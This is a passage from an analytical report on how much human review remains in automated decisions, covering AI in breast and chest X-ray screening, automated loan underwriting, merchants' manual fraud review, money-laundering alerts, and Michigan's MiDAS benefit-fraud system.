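| Examinations rated normal or low-risk | Number | Cancers radiologists found | Examinations per cancer |
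|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, one radiologist | 53,438 | 14 | 3,817 |
| PRAIM, with Vara's viewer | 154,891 | 20 | 7,745 |
| PRAIM, without Vara's viewer | 107,164 | 25 | 4,287 |

In PRAIM, radiologists who worked without the viewer found cancers in these examinations at nearly twice the rate of those who used it. The numbers are small and radiologists chose whether to use the viewer, so chance or selection may explain the gap. The gap is also consistent with automation bias, in which readers look less carefully at an image already tagged normal. If so, an attentive reader could find more than the 20 cancers.

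The number of cancers that go unread also depends on the threshold. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports the software's scores for 949 cancers found by screening and 12,642 examinations of women without cancer. One can use these scores to work out what would have happened if nobody had read the images below a given threshold.

| Scores left unread | Share of healthy women's images | Screen-detected cancers |
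|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3 (0.3%) |
| 1 to 3 | 41% | 6 (0.6%) |
| 1 to 5 | 58% | 15 (1.6%) |
| 1 to 7 | 73% | 26 (2.7%) |

Leaving images with the lowest score unread would save nearly a quarter of the work and miss 3 of 949 cancers. Each further rise in the threshold would miss more cancers relative to the work it saves. Leaving scores 1–7 unread instead of 1–5 would remove about another 15% of healthy women's images from the workload but miss 11 more cancers, compared with 3 for the first 24%. A programme that starts at the bottom of the scale and later raises its threshold, as Denmark did with single reading, should therefore not assume that its early results still apply.

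An earlier simulation, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019), found a worse trade-off. Cutting the workload by 17% missed 1% of cancers, and cutting it by 47% missed 7%. Its cases came from experiments on radiologists' performance, so the results are not directly comparable. Software has also improved since. In another Norwegian dataset, a newer version of the program used in MASAI gave the highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share stayed at about 45%.

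Vara's certificate does not oblige any country to adopt autonomous reporting. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* notes that adoption depends on national guidelines, and Germany's currently require two readers. Vara expected no programme to switch immediately, and neither news report names one that had. In breast screening, autonomous reporting has been certified and tested in simulations, while single reading with AI is in routine use in the Capital Region of Denmark.

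Eye care had autonomous diagnosis much earlier. In April 2018 the American regulator authorised IDx-DR to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a clinician interpreting the result. The Next Web calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical field. But IDx-DR is used in primary care, where there may be no eye specialist to replace, so it can test patients who would otherwise have gone untested. Vara's certificate, by contrast, allows a screening programme to withdraw people who already read women's mammograms.

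### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays usually have only one reader, so automating that reading leaves no human reader. Chest films are also harder for software to read than mammograms, because they can show anything from a broken rib to a collapsed lung or an early tumour. Yet autonomous reporting was certified in Europe for chest X-rays four years before it was for breast screening. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a certificate for ChestLink, which reports films where it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists.

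*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on old films from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software would have correctly cleared 120 films, which is 28% of the normal ones. That would have saved little work, because most of these patients had something wrong with them and the 120 films were only 8% of the total. It would also have cleared 10 abnormal films, one of which showed a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more, including about 6% of the critical findings, so the software was very cautious by comparison.

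Films that family doctors request are more often normal, so automating the reporting of normal films could save more work there. Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world performance of autonomously reporting normal chest radiographs in NHS trusts*, studied software in use in Somerset since December 2022 and in Calderdale and Huddersfield since March 2023. Over six weeks it labelled 930 of 4,654 films, or 20%, as normal with high confidence. Of those, 36 were not normal, though the radiologists who audited them considered none of the abnormalities clinically significant. The paper describes the software both as decision support and as a way to report films autonomously, so it is weak evidence that anyone had stopped reading the films.

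Storey and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at five NHS hospitals, with 63,083 films over 12 months. It was a silent trial, meaning that the software ran in the background and did not affect anyone's care. *The AI Bouncer at the X-Ray Club* reports that the software classed 20% of films as normal and that experts found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly abnormalities that were subtle or partly hidden by other structures. The published miss rate of 0.05% divides those 31 by all the films, including the 80% that radiologists would still read. Among the roughly 12,600 films that would have gone unread, the rate is about 1 in 400.

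If a hospital only moves those films to the bottom of the queue, 31 patients wait longer for a diagnosis, but if it stops reading them, those patients go home with a normal report. The same software, with the same error rate, could therefore be acceptable for reordering a worklist but not for autonomous reporting.

### What radiologists say

Few of the radiologists in these studies defend double reading of every mammogram. ScreenTrustCAD's senior author, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in screening. Fiona Gilbert, who co-leads EDITH, points out that less than 1% of mammograms show cancer and that specialists could spend more time with patients. A researcher quoted by Imperial College London expects radiologists to spend the saved hours on needle biopsies and sees no threat to their livelihoods.

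Others worry about how the software will behave outside a trial. Lee and Friedewald, who brought up the failure of computer-aided detection, call for "a dose of skepticism" about its successor. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, supports wider use but wants continuous monitoring because the effects may differ between programmes and change over time. Sian Taylor-Phillips, the other leader of EDITH and a professor of population health, is concerned about needless recalls and finding mild disease that would never have caused symptoms. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that AI will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

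There is less support for removing the last reader. Jessie Gommers, the first author of MASAI's full results, said that the trial does not support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every examination. Vejborg's comparison with earlier images gives a specific reason for keeping a human reader. The best argument for removing that reader is that a programme short of radiologists might find more cancers by screening another age group, or prevent more harm by shortening the wait for biopsies, than by having someone read 3,800 low-risk images to find one cancer. None of the trials measured the benefit of using the saved hours elsewhere.

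## Loan underwriting: from loan officers to automatic approval

Some lenders make a much larger share of individual decisions without human involvement than any breast-screening programme does. The lending marketplace Upstart arranged 34% of its loans without staff involvement in 2017, and 91% by 2026. The effects of automation are harder to judge in lending than in screening, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

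### What an underwriter does

An underwriter decides whether to lend to an applicant and sets the amount, interest rate and length of the loan. She checks the applicant's identity and income, judges how likely he is to default, and sometimes makes an exception to the usual rules. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, describes this work at American car lenders. An underwriter may notice that a stated income is implausibly high for the applicant's occupation and ask for documents. She may see that a low credit score comes from an old bankruptcy, which typically stays on a credit report for seven to ten years, and that the applicant's finances are now sound. Or she may approve the loan on condition that he makes a larger down payment or picks a cheaper car.

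Liu studied loans from 2011 to 2015 at a Chinese small-business lender. Its loan officers had applicants' accounting reports and made phone calls to find out more. Economists call what officers learn from such calls soft information because it is hard to reduce to a number.

Lenders automated these tasks one at a time, beginning with the judgement of risk. A scorecard adds points for some facts, such as a long record of paying on time, and subtracts them for others, such as recent missed payments. The lender converts the total into a default rate, as Ana's lender did with her score of 640. The FICO score, which most American lenders use, dates from 1989. An officer can read a score alongside the rest of the file, so a scorecard doesn't have to replace the officer. But if she follows it closely, the score is in effect the decision, as the European Union's highest court ruled in a case about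 the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

Scores also changed the terms that lenders offered. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a large car-finance company that adopted automated scoring and estimated that its profit rose by about $1,000 per loan. Screening out risky borrowers and offering more generous loans to safe ones contributed about equally to the increase.

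In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, introduced Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector, which automated the underwriting decision itself. Khoei explains that these systems compare an application with the companies' guidelines and return "Accept" if the loan is eligible for purchase or "Caution" if a person must underwrite it. A similar system for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration returns "Accept" or "Refer". Even after an "Accept", the lender still has to verify that the payslips are genuine, so the share of mortgages with an "Accept" would overstate the share that no person handled.

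### Ana's application at an automated lender

Suppose Ana takes her request for $6,000 to Upstart. Its models estimate how likely she is to default or to repay early. According to Upstart's December 2020 prospectus, the models used more than 1,600 variables, while bank models commonly used 8 to 15. Upstart (2020) told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, that the variables include education and employment history. Upstart uses other models to check for a false identity, a false income, or "loan stacking", in which someone borrows from several lenders before any of them can see the other loans.

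Upstart's software applies the credit policy set by each partner bank. Applicants who qualify see an offer. If they accept it and the software can confirm their identity and income, they get the money without anyone at Upstart opening their file. If their documents don't match, a member of staff checks them. The bank may keep the loan, but institutional investors bought 61% of Upstart's lending by value in the first half of 2026.

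Any person Ana deals with at Upstart therefore probably checks documents. In its accounts, the company describes staff who handle "loan onboarding, verification and servicing", while its models estimate the risk. Upstart's automation figure probably rose more because these checks were automated than because of any change in who judges credit risk.

### From 34% to 91%

The first six rows below come from the prospectus, and the last two from Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026). The final column is the number of loans multiplied by the share that was not fully automated.

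| Period | Loans | Fully automated | Loans involving Upstart staff (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 70,457 | 34% | 46,500 |
| 2018 | 114,125 | 53% | 53,600 |
| 2019 | 215,122 | 66% | 73,100 |
| January–March 2020 | 84,214 | 70% | 25,300 |
| April–June 2020 | 11,876 | 58% | 5,000 |
| July–September 2020 | 80,893 | 69% | 25,100 |
| April–June 2025 | 372,599 | 92% | 29,800 |
| April–June 2026 | 558,014 | 91% | 50,200 |

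The last count is probably a little high, because the total includes draws on a revolving credit line that the percentage excludes.

The automated share of Upstart's loans roughly doubled between 2017 and 2020. Stock Analysis' *Upstart Holdings Operating Metrics* (2026) puts it at 89% in the last quarter of 2023 and between 90% and 92% in each later quarter until September 2025. Upstart attributes the increase to better models and a simpler application process, and says that fraud stayed very low.

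The share of Upstart's loans that staff handled fell from 66% in 2017 to 34% in 2019, but the number they handled rose because lending grew so fast. When the pandemic began, the share with human involvement rose from 30% to 42% in one quarter, even though the number of such loans fell by four-fifths, because Upstart arranged 86% fewer loans in total.

The share of loans that are fully automated has levelled off at about 90%, but automation may still be rising within each type of loan. New products can start with more human checks, and adding them lowers the average even if every product is becoming more automated. Upstart (2024) told shareholders that 80% of its small-dollar loans were fully automated in late 2023, compared with 89% of its loans overall. It also warns that the overall figure may change with the mix of loans.

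The definition of a fully automated loan has also become looser. In 2020, it meant that no human was involved from the first request until the money was paid out. The current exceptions, for partners' staff and for the last steps of car and home-equity loans, came later, so some of the 91% might not have counted as fully automated under the 2020 definition.

Both definitions leave out refused applicants. Outsiders can estimate how many inquiries the figure omits because Upstart also publishes the share of inquiries that become loans, but it plans to stop doing so in its report for the first quarter of 2027. The figure also need not reflect checks by partner banks' staff, but that may change. Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, reports that Upstart plans a national bank to replace its partner banks as the main originator of its loans. Upstart would then make those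 checks itself, and the figure would have to reflect them.

### Lenders that kept their underwriters

Most car buyers in the United States borrow through the dealer, who sends the application to several lenders at once. Companies that bundle car loans into publicly traded securities must report details of every loan, including whether software or a person underwrote it. Khoei used these records to compare lenders and found that Capital One, Ford Credit and CarMax relied almost entirely on software, Toyota, Honda and Ally used both software and people, and Fifth Third Bank used only people. The lenders owned by Nissan and General Motors both specialise in new cars, but Nissan's underwrote more than half of its loans manually, while GM's relied far more on software.

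These shares hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, while Upstart's rose steeply. Khoei attributes the difference between lenders to lasting choices about cost and risk. Software is cheaper and faster, but lenders with close ties to dealers want a person who can use the dealer's knowledge and handle deals that bundle a loan with insurance or servicing. Some lenders also believe that people handle a crisis better than software does.

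The car-loan shares are not directly comparable with Upstart's 91%. They cover only loans that lenders sold to investors, and they record whether a person or software made the credit decision, so a loan may count as automated even if a clerk checked the borrower's payslip. Like Upstart's figure, they leave out applicants the lender refused.

Some small-business lenders use software but leave the final decision to people. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies an online lender whose model recommends an outcome and whose loan officers decide. Such a lender nominally has a review share of 100%.

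### People and software on the same applications

The best evidence on whether humans or software make better loans comes from an experiment at an American car lender. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) analysed 140,000 applications randomly assigned to human underwriters or to software. Random assignment matters because lenders normally give software the easier cases, which would make it look better than it is.

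Loans underwritten by software earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by people and were 6.8% less likely to default. If 10% of the loans underwritten by people defaulted, about 9.3% of those underwritten by software would. The loans underwritten by software also carried higher interest rates, so part of the lender's gain came from charging borrowers more.

In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people did much worse, while the software's performance stayed fairly steady. Lenders that use both usually automate the easy cases and send the harder ones to people, which at this lender would have given people the loans they handled worst.

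One possible reason is the amount of information underwriters have to weigh. According to the supplement by Jansen and colleagues, the lender gave them guidelines to simplify the many risk factors in a loan. Such guidelines may leave out more when many factors matter at once. Another possible reason is a conflict of interest, since an underwriter who wants to please a dealer may nudge a loan over a pricing threshold at the lender's expense. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters' results were worse where they had most to gain from such manipulation.

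Automation can also save time. Khoei cites research by Fuster and colleagues (2019), who found that automation sped up lending without raising default risk. Upstart reported that in late 2023 it closed home equity lines of credit in an average of nine days, compared with an industry average of more than five weeks. The comparison is Upstart's own, and its borrowers may differ from those of other lenders.

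### When the past stopped being a guide

The car-loan experiment took place in a stable economy, so it could not show how well software underwrites loans when borrowers' circumstances suddenly change. Khoei used the pandemic to study this. The lenders owned by Nissan and Volkswagen automated noticeably more loans just above certain credit scores than just below them. At Nissan's lender, the chance that software made the decision rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are much alike, so a difference in their defaults probably comes from whether software or a person underwrote their loans.

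Before the pandemic, default rates did not clearly differ between loans approved by software and those approved by people. Among loans made after it began, those that software approved were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years. This estimate applies only to borrowers for whom the side of the line they fell on determined whether software or a person underwrote the loan, roughly 8 in 100 of those near it. It is hard to accept at face value because it implies that at least 14.3% of these borrowers defaulted when software approved them, more than five times the 2.7% three-year default rate across all loans near the lines.

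A comparison of whole lenders gives a more plausible figure. The three-year default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both methods. The average default rate was 4.7%. The lenders also differed in other ways, but both comparisons link automation to more defaults.

Khoei attributes the gap to information that underwriters had but the models did not yet reflect. Payment holidays and stimulus money had temporarily raised credit scores, and some industries were likely to lay off workers. Underwriters responded with smaller and shorter loans, while the software's decisions changed little until new repayment records arrived. The gap later narrowed, which fits this account. But interest on automated loans also rose relative to the others, which may have caused some defaults.

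Defaults rose mostly among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores, the kind of risky borrowers with whom people had done worse than software in the experiment. Both findings can be true if software assesses risky borrowers better than people do while those borrowers behave like earlier ones, but worse for a time after their behavior changes.

Lenders could make little use of this advantage. Khoei estimates that those with underwriters shifted only 2.6% of their loans from software to people, because existing staff were busy and new ones needed training. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to shift loans to.

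Evidence from other markets is mixed. Khoei cites a Chinese study by Bao and Huang (2021), which found that late payments rose substantially on online lenders' loans but stayed stable on bank loans, though the two kinds of lender often serve different borrowers. Upstart, which had automated about 70% of its loans before the pandemic, reported almost no damage to its partner banks' results. It acknowledged that government help had been substantial and that its model had not been extensively tested in a recession without such help.

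### Who still gets an underwriter

At a car lender that uses both methods, an application goes to an analyst if its terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval or if its data is incomplete or contradictory, for example when a social security number does not match the address. When the Federal Housing Administration's system lacks enough information, it likewise refers the application to an underwriter, who gathers more documents. Rules like these tend to send people to human review if they have unusual income or a thin credit file, meaning too few past debts for a reliable score.

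The analyst cannot fully see which factors led the software to refer the case to her, and she judges it independently. This should reduce automation bias, because she has no detailed assessment to copy.

Many of the people who most need an exception never reach her, however. The software typically refuses applicants with bad credit records, heavy debts or low scores outright. A borrower with a sound income and an old bankruptcy benefits from an analyst's judgement only if his application lands in the middle band. (Consumer-credit rules in the European Union let applicants ask for human intervention.)

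For applicants who do reach an analyst, the car-loan experiment suggests that the lender would often do better to let the software decide. The applicant's interests are different. If an analyst approves a loan that the software would have refused, she gains if she can afford it but may be worse off if she can't. Profit and default rates measure only part of this, because they leave out what happens to people who are refused.

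Discretion seems to help most when loan officers have information that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added more profit beyond the model's recommendations when decisions used more soft information, and less when their interests diverged from the lender's.

A second experiment seems to support discretion, but the reason for its results is less certain. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a credit-scoring company whose clients use its scores to decide how much credit to give other businesses. Half of these lenders, chosen at random, got a slider for adjusting the machine's score. When lenders departed from the recommended credit limit, late payments fell more and customers placed larger orders. This may be because lenders knew their customers, but *Technology is changing lending*, a reply to the study, points out that lenders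 departed from the recommendation most for newer customers, whom they had had the least time to get to know. The slider may instead have worked by drawing lenders' attention to certain information.

### Discretion and bias

A loan officer with the discretion to look past an old bankruptcy can also treat two similar applicants differently because of their race or sex. Hoopes, writing for Upstart to the American standards agency NIST, argues that automation can remove such bias, including unintended bias. In a test Upstart ran using a method set by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, its model approved applicants under 25 about 32% more often, and those with incomes below $50,000 about 13% more often.

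Upstart has a commercial interest in this argument. The test compared its model with a traditional credit model, so the results are evidence that one model approves more people than the other, but not that either is fairer than a loan officer. Khoei offers more direct support by citing Howell and colleagues (2024) for the finding that automation reduces discrimination in credit decisions.

Removing loan officers does not remove bias from the data. A model that uses education history may favour people from wealthier families even if it accurately predicts who will repay. An officer could notice this in an individual case if she is willing to disagree with the software.

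In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were urged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically than when they accepted them automatically (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). Because both groups had officers, the experiment does not show whether a lender should keep them. It does suggest that a lender that keeps officers but expects them to agree with the software wastes much of what they could contribute.

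## Fraud checks on payments and online orders

Like lenders, online shops have to decide whether to trust strangers, but for smaller sums and in less time. A yearly survey of merchants, with results going back to 2006, measures the share of orders that their staff check by hand. This share has fallen so slowly that changes in the survey may account for some of the fall.

### From checkout to parcel

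Suppose Ana orders a $400 camera for delivery to her brother. The shop's software checks the security code on her card, compares her billing address with her bank's records, estimates where her laptop is, and counts that day's orders on the same card. It combines these results into a score, and two thresholds determine whether it accepts the order, rejects it, or holds it for an analyst.

Ana's order goes to an analyst because she has never used her brother's address. The analyst reads her past orders, looks up who owns the phone number, finds the address on a map, and may call her. The analyst then releases or cancels the order. According to CyberSource's *Online Fraud Benchmark Report* (2017), 41% of North American merchants used search engine results to check for fraud, and 36% used social networking sites.

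Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, reported that the average review in 2012 took five minutes, or 15 at small merchants. Ana waits longer because her order joins a queue, and if she placed it at midnight, it may stay there until morning. A short delay hardly matters for a camera that would ship the next day, but it matters a lot for a film download or a takeaway meal.

Some manual checks only enforce a shop's own rules, such as a limit of one games console per customer. In Cybersource's *Global fraud and payments report 2022* (2022), 19% of merchants expected to keep manual review only to enforce such rules.

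### Why card issuers can't wait

The bank that issued Ana's card also checks the payment, but it has to answer within seconds, while she is still at the checkout. An analyst could not open her file in that time. There are also too many payments for people to review. Visa's *Masters of Balance* (2019) reports that Visa and its subsidiary CyberSource process more than 68 billion payments a year. Spending five minutes on each would take about 2.8 million people working full time.

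Issuers therefore leave the decision to software. In doubtful cases, the software can ask the cardholder to prove her identity with a code or a fingerprint, and European rules require such a check for many online purchases above €30. The check can replace human review, even though the cardholder only confirms who she is and nobody at the bank examines the payment. More than four in ten merchants that used 3-D Secure, the card networks' system for these checks, told Visa that sending fewer orders to manual review was one of its main benefits.

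### Nearly twenty years of answers

CyberSource started the merchant survey, and the Merchant Risk Council and Visa now run it together. Its early editions covered only North America, and their results are now available mostly in the trade press. Resourceful Finance Pro's *Do you manually review online orders?* gives figures for 2006 and 2007, MarketingProfs for 2008 and 2009, and Dark Reading's *Visa eCommerce Fraud Report A Mixed Bag* (2011) for 2010.

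Some of these figures for the share of orders reviewed by hand are averages across all merchants, and others cover only merchants that review any. Wholesale Central's *Fighting Payment Fraud* (2009) says that merchants that reviewed any orders by hand checked 33% of their orders in 2007. Only 82% of merchants reviewed any, so the average across all merchants was 27%. Comparing the 33% with the latest figure of 21%, which covers all merchants, would show a fall of 12 percentage points, but half of that would come from the change of denominator.

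The table uses the average across all merchants where possible. For 2011, 2012 and the two surveys around 2016, the figure is the share of merchants that review orders multiplied by the share of orders they review. For 2010 this method gives 17%, the same as the published figure. The inputs come from Digital Commerce 360, Chain Store Age's *Survey* (2016) and CyberSource's 2017 report. The figures since 2021 come from Cybersource's *2021 Global Fraud Report*, its 2022 successor, and the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of Visa's *Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*.

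| Period | Merchants surveyed | Orders reviewed by hand | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | North America | 23% | All merchants |
| 2007 | North America | 27% | All merchants |
| 2008 | North America | 22% | All merchants |
| 2009 | North America | 20% | All merchants |
| 2010 | North America | 17% | All merchants |
| 2011 | North America | 20% | Calculated |
| 2012 | North America | 18% | Calculated |
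| 2016 edition | North America | 24% | Calculated |
| Late 2016 | North America | 20% | Calculated |
| 2018 | Worldwide | 25% | Median |
| Spring 2021 | Worldwide | 20% | Probably only merchants that review |
| Late 2021 | Worldwide | 18% | Probably only merchants that review |
| Late 2023 | Worldwide | 25% | Simple average |
| Late 2024 | Worldwide | 23% | Simple average |
| Late 2025 | Worldwide | 21% | Simple average |

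### Is the fall real?

The share fell by two points over the nineteen years from the first row to the last, but it rose and fell several times in between. The clearest fall was from 27% in 2007 to 17% in 2010, across successive editions of the North American survey. The share rose again in 2011, even though CyberSource's *2011 Online Merchants Made Most Progress Against Fraud in 13 Years* reported that fraudulent orders had dropped from 0.9% to 0.6% of the total.

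Some of the largest changes coincide with changes in method. The 2018 survey used a new sample and methodology, and Visa advised against comparing it with earlier regional reports. The share of orders reviewed rose from 18% to 25% between late 2021 and late 2023, more than it has fallen since. The survey team changed the questionnaire during that period, and the newer figures are simple averages, so a few shops that check every order can raise them.

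The survey answers are also noisy. Merchants in Asia and the Pacific said in spring 2021 that they declined 23% of the orders they reviewed, 16 points more than in the previous survey. By the end of that year, they reported declining 12%. Analysts' habits could hardly have changed that much in eight months, so the swings more likely came from different respondents or rough guesses.

The last three surveys are the most comparable, and Visa describes the fall from 25% to 21% as statistically significant. Two changes in the sample might have affected this result. The 2023 survey included 147 members of the Merchant Risk Council and the next included 70. Members review very few orders by hand, so losing them should have raised the average. The 2025 survey included more merchants from Europe and Latin America, where the share had been 21%, and fewer from North America and Asia, where it had been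 25% and 24%. Moving a quarter of the sample from North America to Europe would lower the average by one point. The recent decline is therefore probably real, at three or four points in two years.

The long-run decline is much less certain. North America is the only region with figures from both ends of the period, and its share was 23% in 2006 and 25% in late 2024.

### Council members and other large merchants

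In the latest survey, council members screened 83% of orders digitally, while other large merchants screened 52%. A year earlier, members reviewed 3% of orders by hand, compared with 26% at other large merchants. Digital and manual checks that year add up to 89% of orders for members and 70% for the others. If merchants counted no order twice, about three in ten orders at the other large merchants had no fraud check that year.

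Members also report lower fraud rates, fewer rejected orders and fewer false rejections, and they win fraud disputes about twice as often. A big merchant can evidently review very few orders by hand without getting poor results.

Other merchants might not do as well if they cut review to 3%. Only 52 members answered the 2024 question about screening. Members are more likely than other large merchants to sell digital goods, and all of them accept cards, while about a quarter of the others do not. More of the members' respondents work in risk and operations, while more of the other merchants' respondents are senior managers or IT staff, who may know less about what happens in the review queue.

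Visa found a similar pattern in 2018. Merchants that gave equal weight to revenue, fraud losses and costs were less likely to review orders by hand, and spent 10 minutes on each review, compared with 15 at other merchants. Payments that customers' banks reversed because of fraud made up 0.1% of these merchants' sales, compared with 0.4% at the others. Visa sells automated screening, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. The comparison also doesn't show that less review caused the lower losses.

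### What an 18% decline rate says

Analysts decline about 18% of the orders they review and release the other 82%. In 2017, North American merchants were releasing 89%, which CyberSource took as a sign that they reviewed more orders than necessary. But review can be worthwhile even if most of the orders turn out to be fine.

Suppose a shop sells an item for $100 that cost it $70, and a review costs $4. Its software holds 100 orders for review, and 18 are fraudulent. If the shop accepts them all, it earns $2,460 on the 82 good orders and loses $1,260 on the bad ones, a profit of $1,200. If it rejects them all, it earns nothing. If an analyst sorts them perfectly, the shop earns $2,460 and pays $400 for the reviews, leaving $2,060. Review therefore adds $860 compared with accepting every order, though its only effect on the 82 good orders is to delay them.

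With $20 items and the same profit margin, accepting everything would earn $240 and reviewing everything only $92. The decline rate is 18% in both cases, so it can't show by itself whether review increases profit.

It also can't show whether the analysts are right. Suppose half of the 18 orders they declined at the $100 shop were genuine. Accepting everything would then have earned $2,100, $40 more than the shop earned with review. The shop would probably not notice, because a wrongly cancelled order, like a wrongly refused loan, leaves little evidence of the mistake.

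The decline rate in the 2024 survey was between 16% and 23% in every region and size group, and among both members and non-members. Although members send few orders to analysts, they don't decline most of these, probably because their software rejects the worst orders itself and leaves analysts the doubtful ones.

### Genuine orders that shops refuse

Merchants call the rejection of a genuine order a false positive or a "customer insult". In the latest survey, 65% of merchants put their false-positive rate between 2% and 10%, mostly towards the lower end. More merchants chose 2% to 5% than the year before and fewer chose 2% or less, so false rejections may be rising. Among council members, 41% reported a rate below 2%, while 44% of other large merchants reported a rate above 5%.

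These percentages are hard to interpret because the question's wording, a rate "on eCommerce orders", could mean a share of all orders or only of rejected ones. Visa reported in 2024 that merchants rejected about 6% of orders for suspected fraud, or 60 in every 1,000. If 5% of those rejections were wrong, merchants would be turning away 3 genuine orders in every 1,000. They would be turning away 50 if the 5% referred to all orders, and five out of six rejections would be mistakes. In the 2017 North American report, which measured the rate as a share of rejected orders, merchants believed that up to 10% of the orders they rejected were genuine.

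Both readings rely on guesswork, because a refused customer may buy the camera elsewhere and only 68% of the merchants in the 2017 report tried to track such cases. A shop could measure the rate of mistaken refusals by accepting a small random sample of the orders its software would have rejected and counting how many prove fraudulent, though it would lose some goods. Reviewing more of the held orders would not reveal these mistakes, because analysts never see the orders that software rejects outright.

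### Why the share falls so slowly

Merchants' rate of human review fell from 23% to 21% in nineteen years, the slowest documented decline. By comparison, the share of Upstart's loans that involved its staff fell from 66% to 9% in nine years.

One possible reason is that the steep part of the decline was already over by 2006, when merchants manually reviewed only about a quarter of orders. They had less to cut than a lender whose staff still handled most loans. But council members have cut manual review to 3% of orders, so 20% is not a technical limit.

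Merchants do not seem attached to manual review either. In spring 2021, 65% wanted to reduce or eliminate it, and by 2021 it took 36% of their fraud budgets, compared with a planned 52% in 2013. Many may lack software they trust enough to reduce it further. In the latest survey, 80% reported trouble with data or technology, such as inaccurate machine-learning tools. Fraudsters also adapt. In 2010, merchants told CyberSource that fraudulent orders were becoming harder to distinguish from good ones, and the share of orders they reviewed rose the following year.

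Merchants also have more reason than lenders to check a doubtful case. A shop loses the goods if it accepts a fraudulent order and loses the sale if it rejects a genuine one, so it bears much of the cost of both errors. This helps explain why a shop would keep paying analysts to review orders even though the analysts approve most of them.

The survey averages over merchants rather than orders, so it may also understate the decline. In the 2017 report, the smallest merchants reviewed 47% of their orders and the largest 8%. If large merchants have since gained a bigger share of online sales, the chance that a person reviews a typical order has fallen further than the survey average. Of these explanations, this one and the shortage of trusted software best fit the gap between merchants.

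### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also look for money laundering, usually after a payment has gone through. Software raises an alert when, for example, a customer makes several cash deposits just under $10,000, because American banks must report cash transactions above that amount. An analyst reads the account's history and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who may file a suspicious activity report with the government. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects the suspicious facts, so a person has time to review the case.

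The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, reported in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) that banks in its study reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. A single report can cover several alerts, but by this rough measure about 96% of alerts were false, compared with the 82% of held orders that shops release.

A bank can reduce the number of alerts its analysts review by having a second model score them and close the least suspicious ones unread. Suppose 40 of 1,000 alerts deserve a report, and the model closes 500 alerts, including one of those 40. The analysts then have half as many alerts to review, but the bank misses one report. If the bank audits 50 of the closed alerts at random, it has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the mistake, so it needs to repeat such audits over a long period to learn how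 often the model is wrong.

American supervisors have encouraged banks to experiment with new technology. In a joint statement in December 2018, five agencies, including the Federal Reserve, said a failed pilot should not in itself bring criticism. They also said that if artificial intelligence found suspicious activity that a bank's existing process had missed, they would not automatically conclude that the process was deficient. The statement did not relax the duty to report suspicious activity, and it set no minimum share of alerts that people must read.

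## Fraud findings in public benefits

Banks have analysts review money-laundering alerts, but in October 2013 Michigan stopped having staff review suspected fraud in its unemployment benefits. Its software could now flag a claimant for suspected fraud, find her guilty, set the penalty and start collecting it. Australia did something similar with welfare debts in 2015. In lending and online retail, staff reviewed a shrinking share of cases over many years. These two governments removed the check in one step, and official inquiries later worked out how often the results were wrong.

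The losses from errors also fell on different people. A shop that cancels a genuine order loses a sale, but an agency that wrongly accuses a former claimant loses nothing at first, and gains money if she pays. If the agency counts only its own losses, it has no financial reason to pay for review.

### From a mismatch to a penalty

Michigan's software was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked. MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported each quarter and flagged anyone who had received both in the same quarter. Receiving both can be legitimate, since a person can work in January and lose her job in February. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If they didn't, MiDAS spread the quarter's pay evenly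 over 13 weeks, so someone who had worked only in January appeared to have earned wages in March.

The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire on whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with a list of reasons to choose from. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact received the questionnaire in an online account, along with an email that did not mention fraud. MiDAS searched back six years, so it also sent questionnaires to people who had stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to check the account or update an old address.

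Online claimants had 10 days to reply, and other claimants had 14. If a claimant did not reply, the software recorded that she had misled the agency on purpose. It recorded the same finding if she chose any of three of the eight listed reasons, including "I needed the money", even if she denied any intent.

The agency then sent her two notices, one explaining the overpayment and the other asserting, without giving a reason, that she had acted deliberately. Unless she appealed within 30 days, the agency demanded the benefits back with interest of 1% a month and a penalty. The penalty was four times any overpayment of $500 or more, and usually twice any smaller one. If she didn't pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

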